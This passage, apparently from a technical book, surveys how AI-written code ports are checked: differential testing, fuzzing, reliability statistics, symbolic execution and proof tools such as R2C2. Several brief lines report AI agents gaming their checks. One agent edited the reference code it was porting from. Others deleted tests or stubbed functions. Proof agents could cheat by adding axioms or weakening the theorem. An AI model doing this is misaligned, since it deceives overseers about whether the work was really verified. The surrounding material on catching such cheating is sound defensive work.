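All of this works best when the same input always produces the same output. In real software it often doesn't.

Floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions, are a common cause. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations matters: (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, tested AI ports of scientific programs from one system for parallel computing to another. They found that exact comparison raised too many false alarms, so they accept differences below a threshold. If the program has no tolerance of its own, they measure the distance between the two lists of results, x and y, in one of three ways:

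- Total difference = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|
- Euclidean distance = √(Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²)
- Largest difference = max |xᵢ − yᵢ|

How differences are measured can decide whether a fault shows up. The total difference is 0.001 if a million results are each off by 0.000000001, but also if a single result is off by 0.001, which is much more likely to be a real fault. Measuring the largest difference tells the two cases apart.

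A tolerance doesn't help when a program turns a number into a decision. If a controller closes a valve whenever the pressure exceeds 0.6, one of the two sums above closes it and the other leaves it open. Somebody then has to decide whether a difference that close to the limit matters.

Ludwig and colleagues also describe a real fault in a ported simulation of nerve cells. The port was missing the line of code that counts down the pause after a cell fires. The original and the port gave matching results on three standard inputs from the developers, with up to 500,000 cells. A generated input with only 1,280 cells and a single time step exposed the fault. The results differed by about 0.001, which was also the program's tolerance, so a looser tolerance might have hidden the fault.

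Differences in output order also cause false alarms. Rust's standard hash table, for instance, can list the same entries in a different order on each run. Sorting both outputs before comparing them solves this, unless the order matters, as it would for a series of commands to a motor.

If a program reads the clock or draws random numbers, both versions need to receive the same values. The programmer vjeux had Claude port a Pokémon battle simulator of about 100,000 lines from JavaScript to Rust. Both versions started from the same random seed, which fixed every chance event in a battle. Claude repaired the port until the first 100 battles matched, then the first 1,000, and kept expanding the test to 2.4 million battles, of which 80 (0.003%) still differed. Claude sometimes changed the copy of the JavaScript code it was supposed to follow. Li and colleagues prevent this by giving their agents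 read-only access to the original.

Ludwig and colleagues check timing only roughly. They stop a port that takes, say, ten times as long as the original and exclude that run from their correctness results. For a brake controller, the script would have to compare timing precisely, on the car's own hardware.

Hidden state is anything a program remembers from earlier inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the example of a calculator that shows the result of 1+11+1 when 1+1 is entered twice without clearing. Böhme suggests restoring the program and its whole environment to the same state before each test. Resetting makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal faults that appear only after weeks of operation. Finding those requires long sequences of inputs without a reset.

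Concurrency makes comparison harder. When several threads run at once, their timing varies, and the original may give different results for the same input. It is sensible to first run the original twice on each input and compare the results. Where they differ, the tester can run it many more times, collect the outcomes and check whether the port's result is among them. This approximates refinement, but an outcome that the original allows but produces too rarely to appear in those runs will look like a fault in the port. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only single-threaded programs that always give the same result, which excludes many controllers.

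Finally, a fuzzer will generate inputs the original was never meant to receive. Weiss and colleagues count a crash only if the port crashes and the original does not. Hassnain's stricter rule counts a difference only if the C program runs on that input without triggering automatic detectors for memory errors and undefined behaviour. The C program must also give the same result at three levels of compiler optimisation and under both of C's conventions for storing characters.

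That is a fair way to judge a translator, but like refinement, it accepts the port of `magnitude` that returns 7 for the lowest number. Developers of a safety-critical port should therefore have a person examine the excluded inputs.

### Checks that compared nothing

Hassnain re-tested the published ports of 11 AI translation systems, including RustMap, and found faulty ports from every system. The programs were mostly utilities, libraries and programming exercises. Of the 160 defects found, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty ports. For 81 of those, the check as released never compared the original and the port on an input that exposes the defect.

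A system called VERT ported a function that computes hexagonal numbers with the formula n(2n − 1). For n = 3 the answer is 15, but the port returns 9. VERT's records list this port as having passed fuzzing, but the fuzzing command supplied with it only replays saved inputs, and 504 of VERT's 506 programs came with no saved inputs.

The fuzzer in a different system, FLOURINE, correctly rejected all six faulty ports that Hassnain found, but the developers still published them as successes, apparently because they had packaged the first attempt at each port instead of the accepted one. A safety-critical project would need a record proving that the deployed port is the one that passed.

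Planted faults, like those used to calculate a mutation score, would expose a check that compares nothing. Among the developers of the 34 systems in Hassnain's survey, only Dasu and colleagues had tested their check this way. Hassnain also planted faults to measure how many the re-test would catch. It caught 91% of them in one system's port but only 20% in another's, largely because the inputs never reached the faulty code. The true number of defects is therefore probably higher than 160.

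### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a working comparison runs for a long time and finds nothing. The port of `magnitude` that returns 7 differs from the old binary on one input in 4,294,967,296. If p is the chance that a random input exposes the fault, the chance that n inputs find it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a port differs from the original on only one value of a 32-bit input, a million uniformly random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding the fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 13 billion tests. Testing every possible value once takes a third as many and is certain to find the fault. But a function that takes two 32-bit inputs has 18 quintillion possible input pairs, and testing a billion of them per second would take almost 600 years. Symbolic methods can sometimes cover that many without running them one by one.

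A boundary-value test, which uses the ends of each range as inputs, finds the fault in `magnitude` immediately. Hassnain's scripts include these values, along with powers of two and their neighbours. Such tests take so little effort that they should always be included, but they would miss a port that failed only on the input 1,234,567.

The same formula is behind the limit of about 3 ÷ n applied earlier to Bun's tests. To derive it, set the chance of n trials without a failure to 5%:

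(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3 ÷ n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 5% of the time. A million clean trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about one in 333,000. The approximation is too rough for Krieger's seven scenarios, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 35%. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of the tool's uses, it could have passed all seven and still failed in a third of its uses.

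Safety-critical systems often have to meet far lower rates. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With ten thousand copies running continuously, the test would still take about 34 years.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. The other standard reference is *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

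Butler and Finelli also examine possible ways around the limit, such as extrapolating from how the failure rate falls with each repair. The faults left in vjeux's port became rarer as the batches grew. A program in an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse showed a similar trend, failing on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

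Another idea is to keep several versions running and use the majority's output. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently of one another, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An original and its port are likely to fail together even more often, because the port copies the original's design and many of its bugs.

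Speeding up the tests can work for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs every second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all cases.

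Parallel running in a large fleet might also help. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day with the port running alongside the original, would accumulate three billion hours in about eight years. But any change to the port would restart the count, and the result would only put an upper bound on how often the port differs from the original. It wouldn't include accidents caused by a fault that both programs share.

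Critical software can still be safe in practice, and Strigini (2025) notes that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. Strigini also recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a required failure rate of one in a billion flights into a claimed fact. Testing alone can't establish such a low rate in advance, so confidence in it has to come partly from other evidence.

### What the calculation assumes about the inputs

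The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that each input is as likely to occur in the test as in real use. Inputs that guided the repairs don't meet these assumptions. The interpreters that Wang and colleagues ported did much worse on tests that the agents hadn't seen. For the same reason, vjeux's port would probably differ from the original on more than 0.003% of new battles. Of the 25 systems in Hassnain's survey that run inputs during repair, only six have published results on inputs that the repair loop had never used.

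Fuzzing breaks both assumptions. A coverage-guided fuzzer bases new inputs on earlier ones, so they aren't independent, and it is designed to find unusual cases. Böhme's longer paper on the subject, *STADS* (2018), finds that this biases estimates of what remains undiscovered, but that the bias shrinks as the fuzzer runs.

This matters for medical devices. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer was used in their security certification. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme proposes estimating the chance that the next input does something new as

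f₁ ÷ n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours, such as branches taken, that have occurred exactly once. If a million inputs have reached 20 branches only once each, the estimate is 1 in 50,000. When no failure has occurred yet, it serves as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

For `magnitude`, a million random inputs would run each of the two branches about half a million times, so the estimate would be zero. That is almost right for uniformly random inputs, since only one in 4.3 billion makes the port fail. But if a broken sensor always sends the lowest number, the port will fail on every reading.

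## Checking every input up to a bound

A symbolic execution tool runs a program on symbols instead of values, so one run covers every input that takes the same path through the code. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) dates the technique to the mid-1970s. For a simple function with two 32-bit inputs, symbolic execution can check in seconds what would take almost 600 years of testing.

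### Turning two programs into one question

The tool starts the absolute-value function `magnitude` without choosing a value for `x`. Both outcomes of the condition `x < 0` are possible, so the tool follows each path separately and records what must be true of `x` on that path, called the path condition. The C function returns `−x` on the path where `x < 0` and `x` on the path where `x ≥ 0`.

The port that returns 7 for the lowest number might look like this:

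```rust
fn magnitude(x: i32) -> i32 {
    if x == i32::MIN { 7 } else if x < 0 { -x } else { x }
}
```

It has three paths. To compare the programs, the tool takes one path from each. Write A for the path condition in the original and a for its result, and B and b for the same things in the port. The programs differ if, for some pair of paths,

∃x : A(x) ∧ B(x) ∧ a(x) ≠ b(x)

In words, is there an x that takes both paths and gives different results? Three of the six pairs are impossible, because no number is both negative and non-negative. These are the other three:

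| Path in the original | Path in the port | Can the results differ? |
|---|---|---|
| x < 0, returns −x | x = −2³¹, returns 7 | yes, at x = −2,147,483,648 |
| x < 0, returns −x | −2³¹ < x < 0, returns −x | no |
| x ≥ 0, returns x | x ≥ 0, returns x | no |

The tool passes each question to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. If the solver finds one, a developer can try it on both programs. If it establishes that none exists, the programs agree on those paths. If it runs out of time, the question remains open. Solvers search without trying the values one by one. Many treat each bit of `x` as a separate yes-or-no unknown, and every contradiction they find rules out a large group of values at once.

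A port that failed only on 1,234,567 would be just as easy to catch, because its code would have to treat that number differently somewhere, and the special case would appear in a path condition.

The result also depends on how the tool models overflow, so anyone relying on that result needs to know which rule the tool used. If 32-bit numbers wrap around, the C function and the release build of `x.abs()` agree on every input. If overflow counts as undefined behaviour, the tool has to exclude the lowest number or report it.

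### Why the cases multiply

Very few programs have only two paths. This one adds up the absolute values of a list:

```c
int total(const int *a, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += magnitude(a[i]);
    return sum;
}
```

Each number in the list is either negative or not, so the program can take 2ⁿ paths through a list of n numbers. Ten numbers give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion. `n` can be as high as 2,147,483,647. Researchers call this path explosion. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) lists loops that depend on the input and nested conditions among the main causes.

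Bounded model checking limits the problem by checking all executions up to a fixed number of loop rounds. The tool writes out the loop body that many times and converts the result into one large formula, instead of following the paths individually. With a limit of two rounds, the loop above becomes:

```c
int sum = 0;
if (0 < n) {
    sum += magnitude(a[0]);
    if (1 < n) {
        sum += magnitude(a[1]);
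        /* limit reached: could 2 < n be true here? */
    }
}
```

If the tool ignores the question in the comment, its result covers only lists of up to two numbers. Alternatively, it can pass the question to the solver. If the solver finds that a third round is impossible, the limit has excluded nothing and the result holds for every input. In `total` a third round is possible, so this extra check fails unless the permitted inputs restrict `n`.

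Checking every input up to a bound misses faults that appear only beyond it. In the port of Bun, for example, a wrong constant caused trouble only after 270,272 file names. A check limited to the first hundred names would have missed it.

Pointers also multiply the cases. When a program first follows an unknown pointer, the pointer may be null, point to a new object or point to one the program has already used, and the tool may have to explore all three possibilities. With a linked list, this repeats at every item, so tools also limit how far they follow pointers. Calls to the operating system need simplified stand-ins, and a mistake in a stand-in can invalidate the result. Some arithmetic, such as multiplying two unknowns, is hard for solvers even when there are few paths.

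Baldoni and colleagues think exhaustive symbolic execution is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. Partial exploration can still be very useful for finding bugs. They report that symbolic tools at Microsoft found nearly 30% of the bugs discovered by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7, and that other methods had missed these bugs. How far to trust a port, though, depends on how much the tool left unexplored.

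### A second Rust version as the oracle

Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, can't analyze C. In *VERT*, Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024) get around this by making two Rust versions of every program. For the first, they compile the original to WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that web browsers can run, and then use a rule-based tool called rWasm to convert the instructions into Rust. The result is practically unreadable, but they trust it to behave like the original and use it as the oracle. A language model writes the second version, which is the actual port. The best model they tried was Claude 2. The method works with any source language that has a WebAssembly compiler, and they ported programs from C, C++ and Go.

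Their system then compares the two versions in three stages:

1. It runs both on random inputs.
2. Kani compares them on all inputs up to a fixed number of loop rounds and ignores longer runs.
3. Kani raises the limit until it can show that no run goes beyond it.

Each stage has 120 seconds. A port passes the first stage if no difference appears in that time, but it fails the second or third if Kani runs out of time. If the port fails a stage, the language model tries again, up to 20 times, with instructions that include any inputs on which earlier attempts went wrong. The benchmark is mostly short programs in the style of programming contests.

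| Language of the original | Programs | Port compiles | Passes random tests | Passes bounded check | Passes full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 520 | 339 | 209 | 193 | 15 |
| C++ | 569 | 539 | 295 | 233 | 19 |

Only about 3% of the programs passed the full check. Loops were the main obstacle. Of the programs that Kani failed to verify, 86% go through their input in an explicit loop. Even the full check covers only lists up to the length of the one in a sample call, so a port that goes wrong on longer lists can pass all three stages.

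However, giving the model the failing inputs helped it repair its code, raising the number of C ports that passed the bounded check from 29 to 193. One faulty port of a Go program had a plus sign where the original had a minus, a mistake that Yang and colleagues think a human reviewer could miss.

The method did worse on 14 excerpts from real C projects that make heavy use of pointers. Seven ports passed the random tests and two passed the bounded check. The researchers took five of the ports on which Kani had run out of time and tried to prove them correct by hand with another tool. They succeeded with three, but one 15-line function needed 92 lines of specification and proof.

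In this paper, "verified" covers all three stages, so a port that has only passed random tests can count. Passing them is especially weak evidence because, as Hassnain found, the released version of VERT's fuzzing command only replays saved inputs, and almost none of the programs have any. Passing the second stage means the port matches the oracle within the limits on loops and lists, assuming the WebAssembly compiler and rWasm made no mistakes.

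### Comparing functions one at a time

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) doesn't need a second Rust version because it compiles both the C and the Rust to LLVM's intermediate language, which the symbolic execution tool KLEE can run. It checks each function separately and replaces the result of any call to another function with a new unknown. It can therefore check a function even if the rest of the port doesn't compile yet.

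KLEE produces a formula for everything that a function returns or changes. For example, the formula for a function that converts capital letters to lowercase adds 40 to the character's code. Bai and Palit turn each formula into a graph, remove differences that come only from the Rust compiler, and count the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. If the count is zero, they call the two results equivalent.

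Bai and Palit compared graphs instead of using a solver because this was simpler to build, and they plan to explore solvers later. Comparing graphs is a cruder test, since two formulas can look different but always give the same value, as x + x and 2 × x do. In two of the libraries, eight of the 59 faults the system reported were false alarms, which Bai and Palit attribute to how KLEE handles arrays.

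The system stops after 180 minutes, follows pointers at most ten levels deep and gives every Rust slice (a view of part of a list) exactly 100 elements. Within these limits, KLEE ran 73% to 91% of the instructions in GPT-4o's ports, depending on the codebase. A verdict of "equivalent" therefore can't cover behaviour that depends on the instructions KLEE didn't run.

The benchmark has 176 functions from five C codebases of 287 to 3,039 lines, which handle things like image files, web addresses and comma-separated tables. GPT-4o produced Rust that compiled for 158 of the functions (89.8%). Of the 328 output values in these ports, 237 (72%) were equivalent to those of the original C code. A function can have several outputs, only some of which are equivalent, so this doesn't mean that 72% of the functions were equivalent.

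Bai and Palit found 12 subtle bugs and 13 simple ones, such as functions with nothing in them. Here is one of the subtle bugs, from the library libcsv. The original sets a block size whenever it receives a valid pointer:

```c
if (p) p->blk_size = size;
```

GPT-4o's port checks the old block size instead:

```rust
if p.blk_size != 0 { p.blk_size = size; }
```

A test that starts with a nonzero block size won't reveal the difference. Symbolic execution reveals it because the port's path condition also requires the old size to be nonzero.

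Another bug arose because C's `switch` statement continues into the next case unless the programmer stops it. Rust's `match` doesn't, and the port didn't account for the difference. A third bug affected text with an invalid second byte. For the bytes C2 and 41 (in hexadecimal), the original returns C2 while the port returns 02. The library's own tests check the error code for such text but not the returned byte.

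In the two libraries that Bai and Palit examined most closely, the original tests could detect only one of the subtle bugs, the one that affected every input. They also read all the ported code for these libraries and found no bug that their system had missed. But a port can still be wrong when no difference is reported. When Kim and colleagues ported VERT's C programs again, they found three wrong ports that neither VERT nor RustAssure detects.

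### Programs small enough to check completely

The eBPF programs that Dasu and colleagues ported are much better suited to symbolic execution. The Linux kernel loads an eBPF program only if its built-in checker can confirm that every loop ends and that memory accesses stay within bounds. A program can call only certain kernel functions, known as helpers. Most of the programs are short, and the largest group in the benchmark, 57 tools for monitoring Linux, averages 175 lines. A symbolic execution tool can often follow every path to its end without cutting any loops short.

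The Heimdall system has a language model write the port, then repairs the port until it compiles and the kernel accepts it. Fixed rules reject risky Rust, such as code that ignores a helper's error result. Heimdall then runs the compiled original and port symbolically and uses the Z3 solver to check whether their behaviour can differ. If a language model attributes a difference to the port, Heimdall sends the port back for repair.

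Dasu and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a program that counts how often each process on the computer reads data. It keeps the counts in a table that survives from one call to the next, and it has two paths:

| Is the process already in the table? | New entry |
|---|---|
| yes, with count v | v + 1 |
| no | 1 |

Both paths return zero. Z3 searches for a process number, a starting table and a key for which the original and the port return different values or leave different entries under that key. Because the key is an unknown, a single query checks every entry in the table.

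The starting table is unknown too, which largely solves the problem of hidden state. If both programs turn any given starting table into the same final table, they will also agree on every later call. The result therefore applies to a program that has been running for weeks, as long as nothing else interferes with the table during a call.

Heimdall explores at most 50,000 paths and has stand-ins for 56 helpers. Six of the 115 programs didn't fully pass. Three of them passed for only some of their entry points (the functions the kernel can call), and the other three were too complex to check at all. A successful port took 17.7 minutes and cost $3.04 on average.

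Dasu and colleagues also had AI agents port 51 of the programs without the check. Every port compiled, and the kernel accepted 71% to 96% of them, depending on the model, but only 12% to 22% were equivalent to their originals. When the same agents used Heimdall, 71% to 98% were equivalent. Across all the experiments, the most common equivalence failure was a wrong value in a table, because the port had updated an entry incorrectly or not at all. In another 27% of these failures, the port kept data in a different kind of storage from the original.

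In this paper, "verified" means that Z3 found no possible difference in return values, tables or reported events, provided that helpers succeed and unwritten memory reads as zero. This result also depends on Heimdall working correctly, which Dasu and colleagues tested more thoroughly than most. They compared its results for 43 types of instruction with those of an independent interpreter, using 200 random inputs for each type, and the only bug they found was in the interpreter. They also compared its results for ten whole programs with those of the real kernel. Finally, they planted 119 changes that altered a program's behaviour, and the equivalence check detected all of them.

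The check doesn't cover timing. When the researchers ran ten verified ports alongside their originals, the results matched in all 1,000 trials, but nine of the ports were slower on average, one by 89%. Symbolic execution also can't show whether a table update is atomic, meaning that no other processor can interrupt it halfway. Heimdall only counts the atomic instructions in each program, which Dasu and colleagues call a coarse measure.

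The researchers also planted bugs in 16 small programs before porting them, and Heimdall reported 13 of them. In the other three cases, the port gave the same output as the faulty original, so Heimdall had no difference to report.

### Applying this to a controller

None of these experiments involved safety-critical software, but some controllers resemble eBPF programs. Developers of these controllers often avoid allocating memory at run time and set a fixed limit on each inner loop, partly to make timing predictable. A complete check seems realistic for a small function in such a controller.

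The main loop is harder to check because it runs for as long as the machine is on. If it runs 100 times a second, checking the first 1,000 rounds covers only ten seconds of operation. Checking a single round from every possible starting state is better, as Heimdall does with its tables. But the solver may then report differences in states that the controller can never reach, such as a valve that is both open and closed. To exclude those, someone has to write down which states are possible and prove that no round leads outside them.

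## Proving a port correct for every input

An invariant is a statement that is true when a loop begins and after every round. Once proved, it holds for any number of rounds, so a proof that uses invariants doesn't need to limit how many rounds the loop runs. In principle people could always prove ports correct this way, but it took so much skilled labour that it rarely seemed worth it, and AI agents can now do much of that labour.

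### Proving the translator or proving each translation

A proof can cover a translator, and with it everything the translator will ever produce, or it can cover a single translation.

The best-known translator that has been proved correct is CompCert, a C compiler. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) explains that such a proof matters because a compiler bug can undo all the careful analysis that makers of safety-critical software do on their source code. Some makers responded by turning off every compiler optimisation and reading the assembly code by hand. This is full human review of a machine translation, which Leroy considers costly and only partly effective.

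For CompCert, Leroy proved the following for every C program P and every compiled program Q, using the notation for behaviour introduced earlier:

Comp(P) = OK(Q) ∧ P is safe ⟹ Beh(Q) ⊆ Beh(P)

If a source program P compiles successfully and never does anything undefined, the compiled program Q does only what P allows. This theorem covers only successful compilations, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it too. The first version took 42,000 lines and about three person-years. Only 14% of those lines are the compiler itself, and 76% are the proof that it works.

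Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, had argued against this approach because every change to a proved compiler, however small, means redoing part of the proof, which discourages people from improving the compiler. They proposed checking each finished translation instead of verifying the translator. An analyser compares the two programs and produces either a counterexample or a detailed proof, and a much simpler program then checks the proof. They wanted that checker to be simple enough to be almost "verifiable by inspection". The work was part of a European project on safety-critical embedded systems.

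The two approaches can be combined. CompCert has to decide which values will share the processor's few registers. A good assignment is hard to find but easy to check, so CompCert leaves the search to unproved code, and Leroy proved only the checker. If the check fails, compilation stops. As Leroy points out, an unproved translator with a proved checker gives as strong a guarantee as a proved translator.

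For ports written by a language model, only translation validation can work.

### Stepping through both programs together

Pnueli and colleagues' example resembles a controller. The original, written in a language called SIGNAL, reads a number, counts down from it to 1, then repeats with the next number forever. The C translation runs a function once per round of an endless loop. Pnueli and colleagues compare the programs at a single line near the end of that function, where each C variable should hold the same value as its SIGNAL counterpart. Between visits to that line, the C program harmlessly passes through half-finished states that match nothing in the original.

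This kind of argument is a simulation proof. Write o for a state of the original, p for a state of the port, and o ~ p when the two match. The proof has three parts:

1. Given the same input, the starting states match.
2. If o ~ p and the port moves from p to p′, the original can move from o, in zero or more steps and with the same effects on the outside world, to some o′ with o′ ~ p′.
3. When matching programs finish, they give the same result.

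The proof must also rule out a port that loops forever while the original stands still.

The function `total` adds up the absolute values in a list. A state of the original matches a state of the port when both programs have processed the same number of elements and have the same sum so far. They match at the start, when neither program has processed anything and both sums are 0. In each round, both programs add the absolute value of the same element, so their states still match. At the end of the list, both return the same sum. This proof covers lists of every length. If the sum overflows, the original's behaviour is undefined, so there is nothing left to prove for that input.

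The hard part is defining "match". The two programs must have equal sums and be at the same element, because otherwise their sums would differ after the next round. Pnueli and colleagues could generate the matching automatically because they knew exactly how their compiler laid out every loop, and because one round of the original always corresponded to one round of the translation. They say there is no chance of an algorithm that does this for every pair of programs. A language model restructures code too freely for their method, so someone has to work out the matching for each port.

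### Why an AI may write the proof

Even an AI agent that nobody trusts can write the proof. In a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly called Coq), a proof is reduced to a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Finding the steps may take hours of failed attempts, but checking them is mechanical. If the agent misunderstands the program or makes up a step, the kernel rejects the proof.

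A proof gives much stronger assurance than testing, where agents have deleted tests and replaced functions with stubs. But an agent can still cheat by weakening the theorem, adding a convenient assumption as an axiom, or using Rocq's command for skipping a step. The people running the agent therefore have to set the theorem in advance and check the finished proof for added axioms and skipped steps.

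### How R2C2 compares C with Rust

Kim and colleagues built R2C2, a tool based on this idea, in November 2026. It proves in Rocq that a Rust port refines its C original.

Their first problem was that researchers have written mathematical models of C and of Rust, but these describe behaviour in different terms, so nobody could state that one program refines the other. R2C2 gets around this by compiling both programs to LLVM's intermediate language, for which Kim and colleagues adapted an existing model. Writing ⊑ for "refines", the full argument is a chain:

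Rust binary ⊑ compiled Rust ⊑ compiled C ⊑ C source

R2C2 proves the middle link. The outer two hold if the compilers are correct.

The other problem is that the two languages lay out the same data differently. A C array is just the address of its first element, and the program has to keep track of the length separately. A Rust `Vec`, or growable list, is a small record with a capacity, an address and a length. Comparing memory byte by byte wouldn't work, so Kim and colleagues relate both layouts to one abstract value, in this case a list of numbers. As long as both memories represent the same list, the proof can ignore where the bytes are. R2C2 has five such abstractions, for lists, strings, records, two-dimensional tables and files.

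Their running example, here with longer variable names, checks whether a list contains a duplicate:

```c
bool has_duplicate(const int *list, size_t len) {
    int copy[len];
    memcpy(copy, list, len * sizeof(int));
    sort(copy, copy + len);
    for (size_t i = 1; i < len; i++) {
        if (copy[i] == copy[i - 1])
            return true;
    }
    return false;
}
```

```rust
pub fn has_duplicate(list: &[i32]) -> bool {
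    let mut copy = list.to_vec();
    copy.sort();
    copy.windows(2).any(|pair| pair[0] == pair[1])
}
```

Both versions copy the list, sort the copy and look for equal neighbours. The C version uses an index to look for them. The Rust version slides a two-element window along the list, and its source has no visible loop. The compiled Rust code does have a loop, but it keeps an address and a count of the elements left instead of an index.

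The proof goes through the two programs from top to bottom. After the copying step, the C array and the Rust `Vec` represent the same list. If the list is too long for C's stack, the original's behaviour is undefined and that case needs no further proof. For the sorting step, the proof uses only a description of what each `sort` function produces, which is a rearrangement of the input in ascending order, and doesn't examine the algorithms. A list of integers has only one such rearrangement, so the array and the `Vec` still match.

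Then come the loops. The invariant is that both copies represent the same sorted list and that, when the C index is i, the Rust window starts at position i − 1, with 1 ≤ i < `len`. For the input 4, 1, 4, the sorted copy is 1, 4, 4, and the loops run like this:

| Round | C index | C compares | Rust window starts at | Rust compares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 with 1 | 0 | 1 with 4 | both continue |
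| 2 | 2 | 4 with 4 | 1 | 4 with 4 | both return true |

In any round, both programs compare the same two numbers. If the numbers are equal or the list has ended, both stop with the same answer. Otherwise both move on by one, and the invariant holds again. This argument about one round replaces a separate check for every length of list.

R2C2 uses two AI agents, and ordinary programs do the rest. One agent matches the C arguments to the Rust arguments, so that the C pair `list` and `len` corresponds to the single Rust argument `list`. R2C2 then generates most of the proof from theorems that Kim and colleagues proved in advance, and the other agent has to prove the part that depends on the two programs. That agent can edit only its own proof files, and R2C2 checks the finished proof for added axioms and skipped steps.

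If the agent concludes that no proof exists, it must propose an input on which the programs differ. R2C2 runs both programs on that input. It runs the C program in an executable version of the LLVM model, which detects undefined behaviour, and rejects the counterexample if any occurs. A rejected proof or counterexample goes back to the agent.

### Results on 519 small programs

The test set was the 519 C programs introduced earlier, which average 13 lines and are not safety-critical. GPT-6 Sol wrote the Rust ports. R2C2 proved 486 of them correct (94%), reported counterexamples for 26 and failed on seven. Four of the failures involve data structures that refer to themselves, such as linked lists, and the other three involve features the tool doesn't support yet, such as closures.

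Only three of the 26 counterexamples exposed real errors in the port. In one program, the C code stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 4,294,967,299 characters, the stored length is 3, so the C code processes three characters and continues. The port truncates the length in the same way when it allocates its list, but then goes through the entire string, runs past the end of the list and panics. Ordinary test suites don't contain a four-gigabyte string, and a fuzzer is unlikely to generate one.

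The other two errors concern memory allocation. When memory runs out, C's `calloc` returns a null pointer, which the caller can check. The ports use Rust's `vec!`, which stops the program. Kim and colleagues think many people would accept this, since `vec!` is normal in Rust and allocation rarely fails. The difference is harder to accept in a medical device, where a caller that checks for the null pointer could sound an alarm, but the port stops before the caller can respond.

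The remaining 23 were the false alarms described earlier. Most came from integer overflow, and three from reading past the end of a row in a table. In one case, the C program computes `sum + 1` to set the width of a table. When `sum` has its largest possible value, the addition overflows, which is undefined in C, so any behaviour of the port is acceptable. But the compiler had already turned the overflow into an ordinary wrap-around. The compiled C program then allocates a table about two billion columns wide, while the port treats the same wrapped number as an impossibly large size and panics.

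Whether these alarms are false depends on the definition of a correct port. They are false if the port has to refine the C source. At least some would count as regressions under the rule that Okhravi and colleagues use for TRACTOR, where C means whatever the compiled program reliably does. A safety-critical team should probably look at all 23.

### Time and cost

Excluding the seven failures, R2C2 took an average of 23.3 minutes and cost an average of $2.91 per port. The medians were lower, at 13.0 minutes and $1.09, because a few difficult programs pulled up the averages. The worst, which has three nested loops, took 5.6 hours and cost $44.31. Programs with more lines, function calls and loops took longer, and the number of lines was the best predictor.

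Using a model with a lower price per token did not make the proofs cheaper. Kim and colleagues reran 21 programs with four models. On the seven hardest, GPT-6.1 Terra cost $40.77 on average, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which has a higher price per token, cost $27.29. Terra also failed to finish one of the seven within six hours.

They also tried something closer to real software, the reference implementation of the QOI image format, with 312 lines of C. R2C2 took 12.6 hours to prove the port's image-reading function correct and 7.0 hours for its image-writing function. The proof treats each function's use of files as a sequence of events, such as opening, reading and closing, and the port must produce the same events in the same order as the original. A port that read a file in one call where the original used several would fail the proof, even if it got the same data. This model of file use also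 leaves out C's buffering, and Kim and colleagues do not claim full support for input and output.

### Comparison with VERT and RustAssure

Kim and colleagues ran the two older tools, which check inputs only up to a bound, on the same 519 ports.

| Tool | Found no difference | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 (proved) | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

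VERT reported counterexamples for 120 ports that R2C2 had proved correct, and none of the counterexamples was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT had called a function with inputs that make no sense, such as an array and a length unrelated to its size. Another 32 were the ports mentioned earlier that VERT rejected for not being strictly equal. In the last 23, VERT had changed the program while preparing it, for example by replacing 64-bit fractions with less precise 32-bit ones.

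RustAssure reported differences for 68 of the proved ports. It sometimes paired the wrong arguments, and it compared unfinished results when it ran out of time. Neither tool found a valid counterexample for any of the three wrong ports. VERT reported a counterexample for the string-length error, but it was one of its nonsensical inputs.

False alarms on this scale are a serious practical problem, because a reviewer who looks into 120 alarms and finds nothing wrong will probably pay less attention to the next one.

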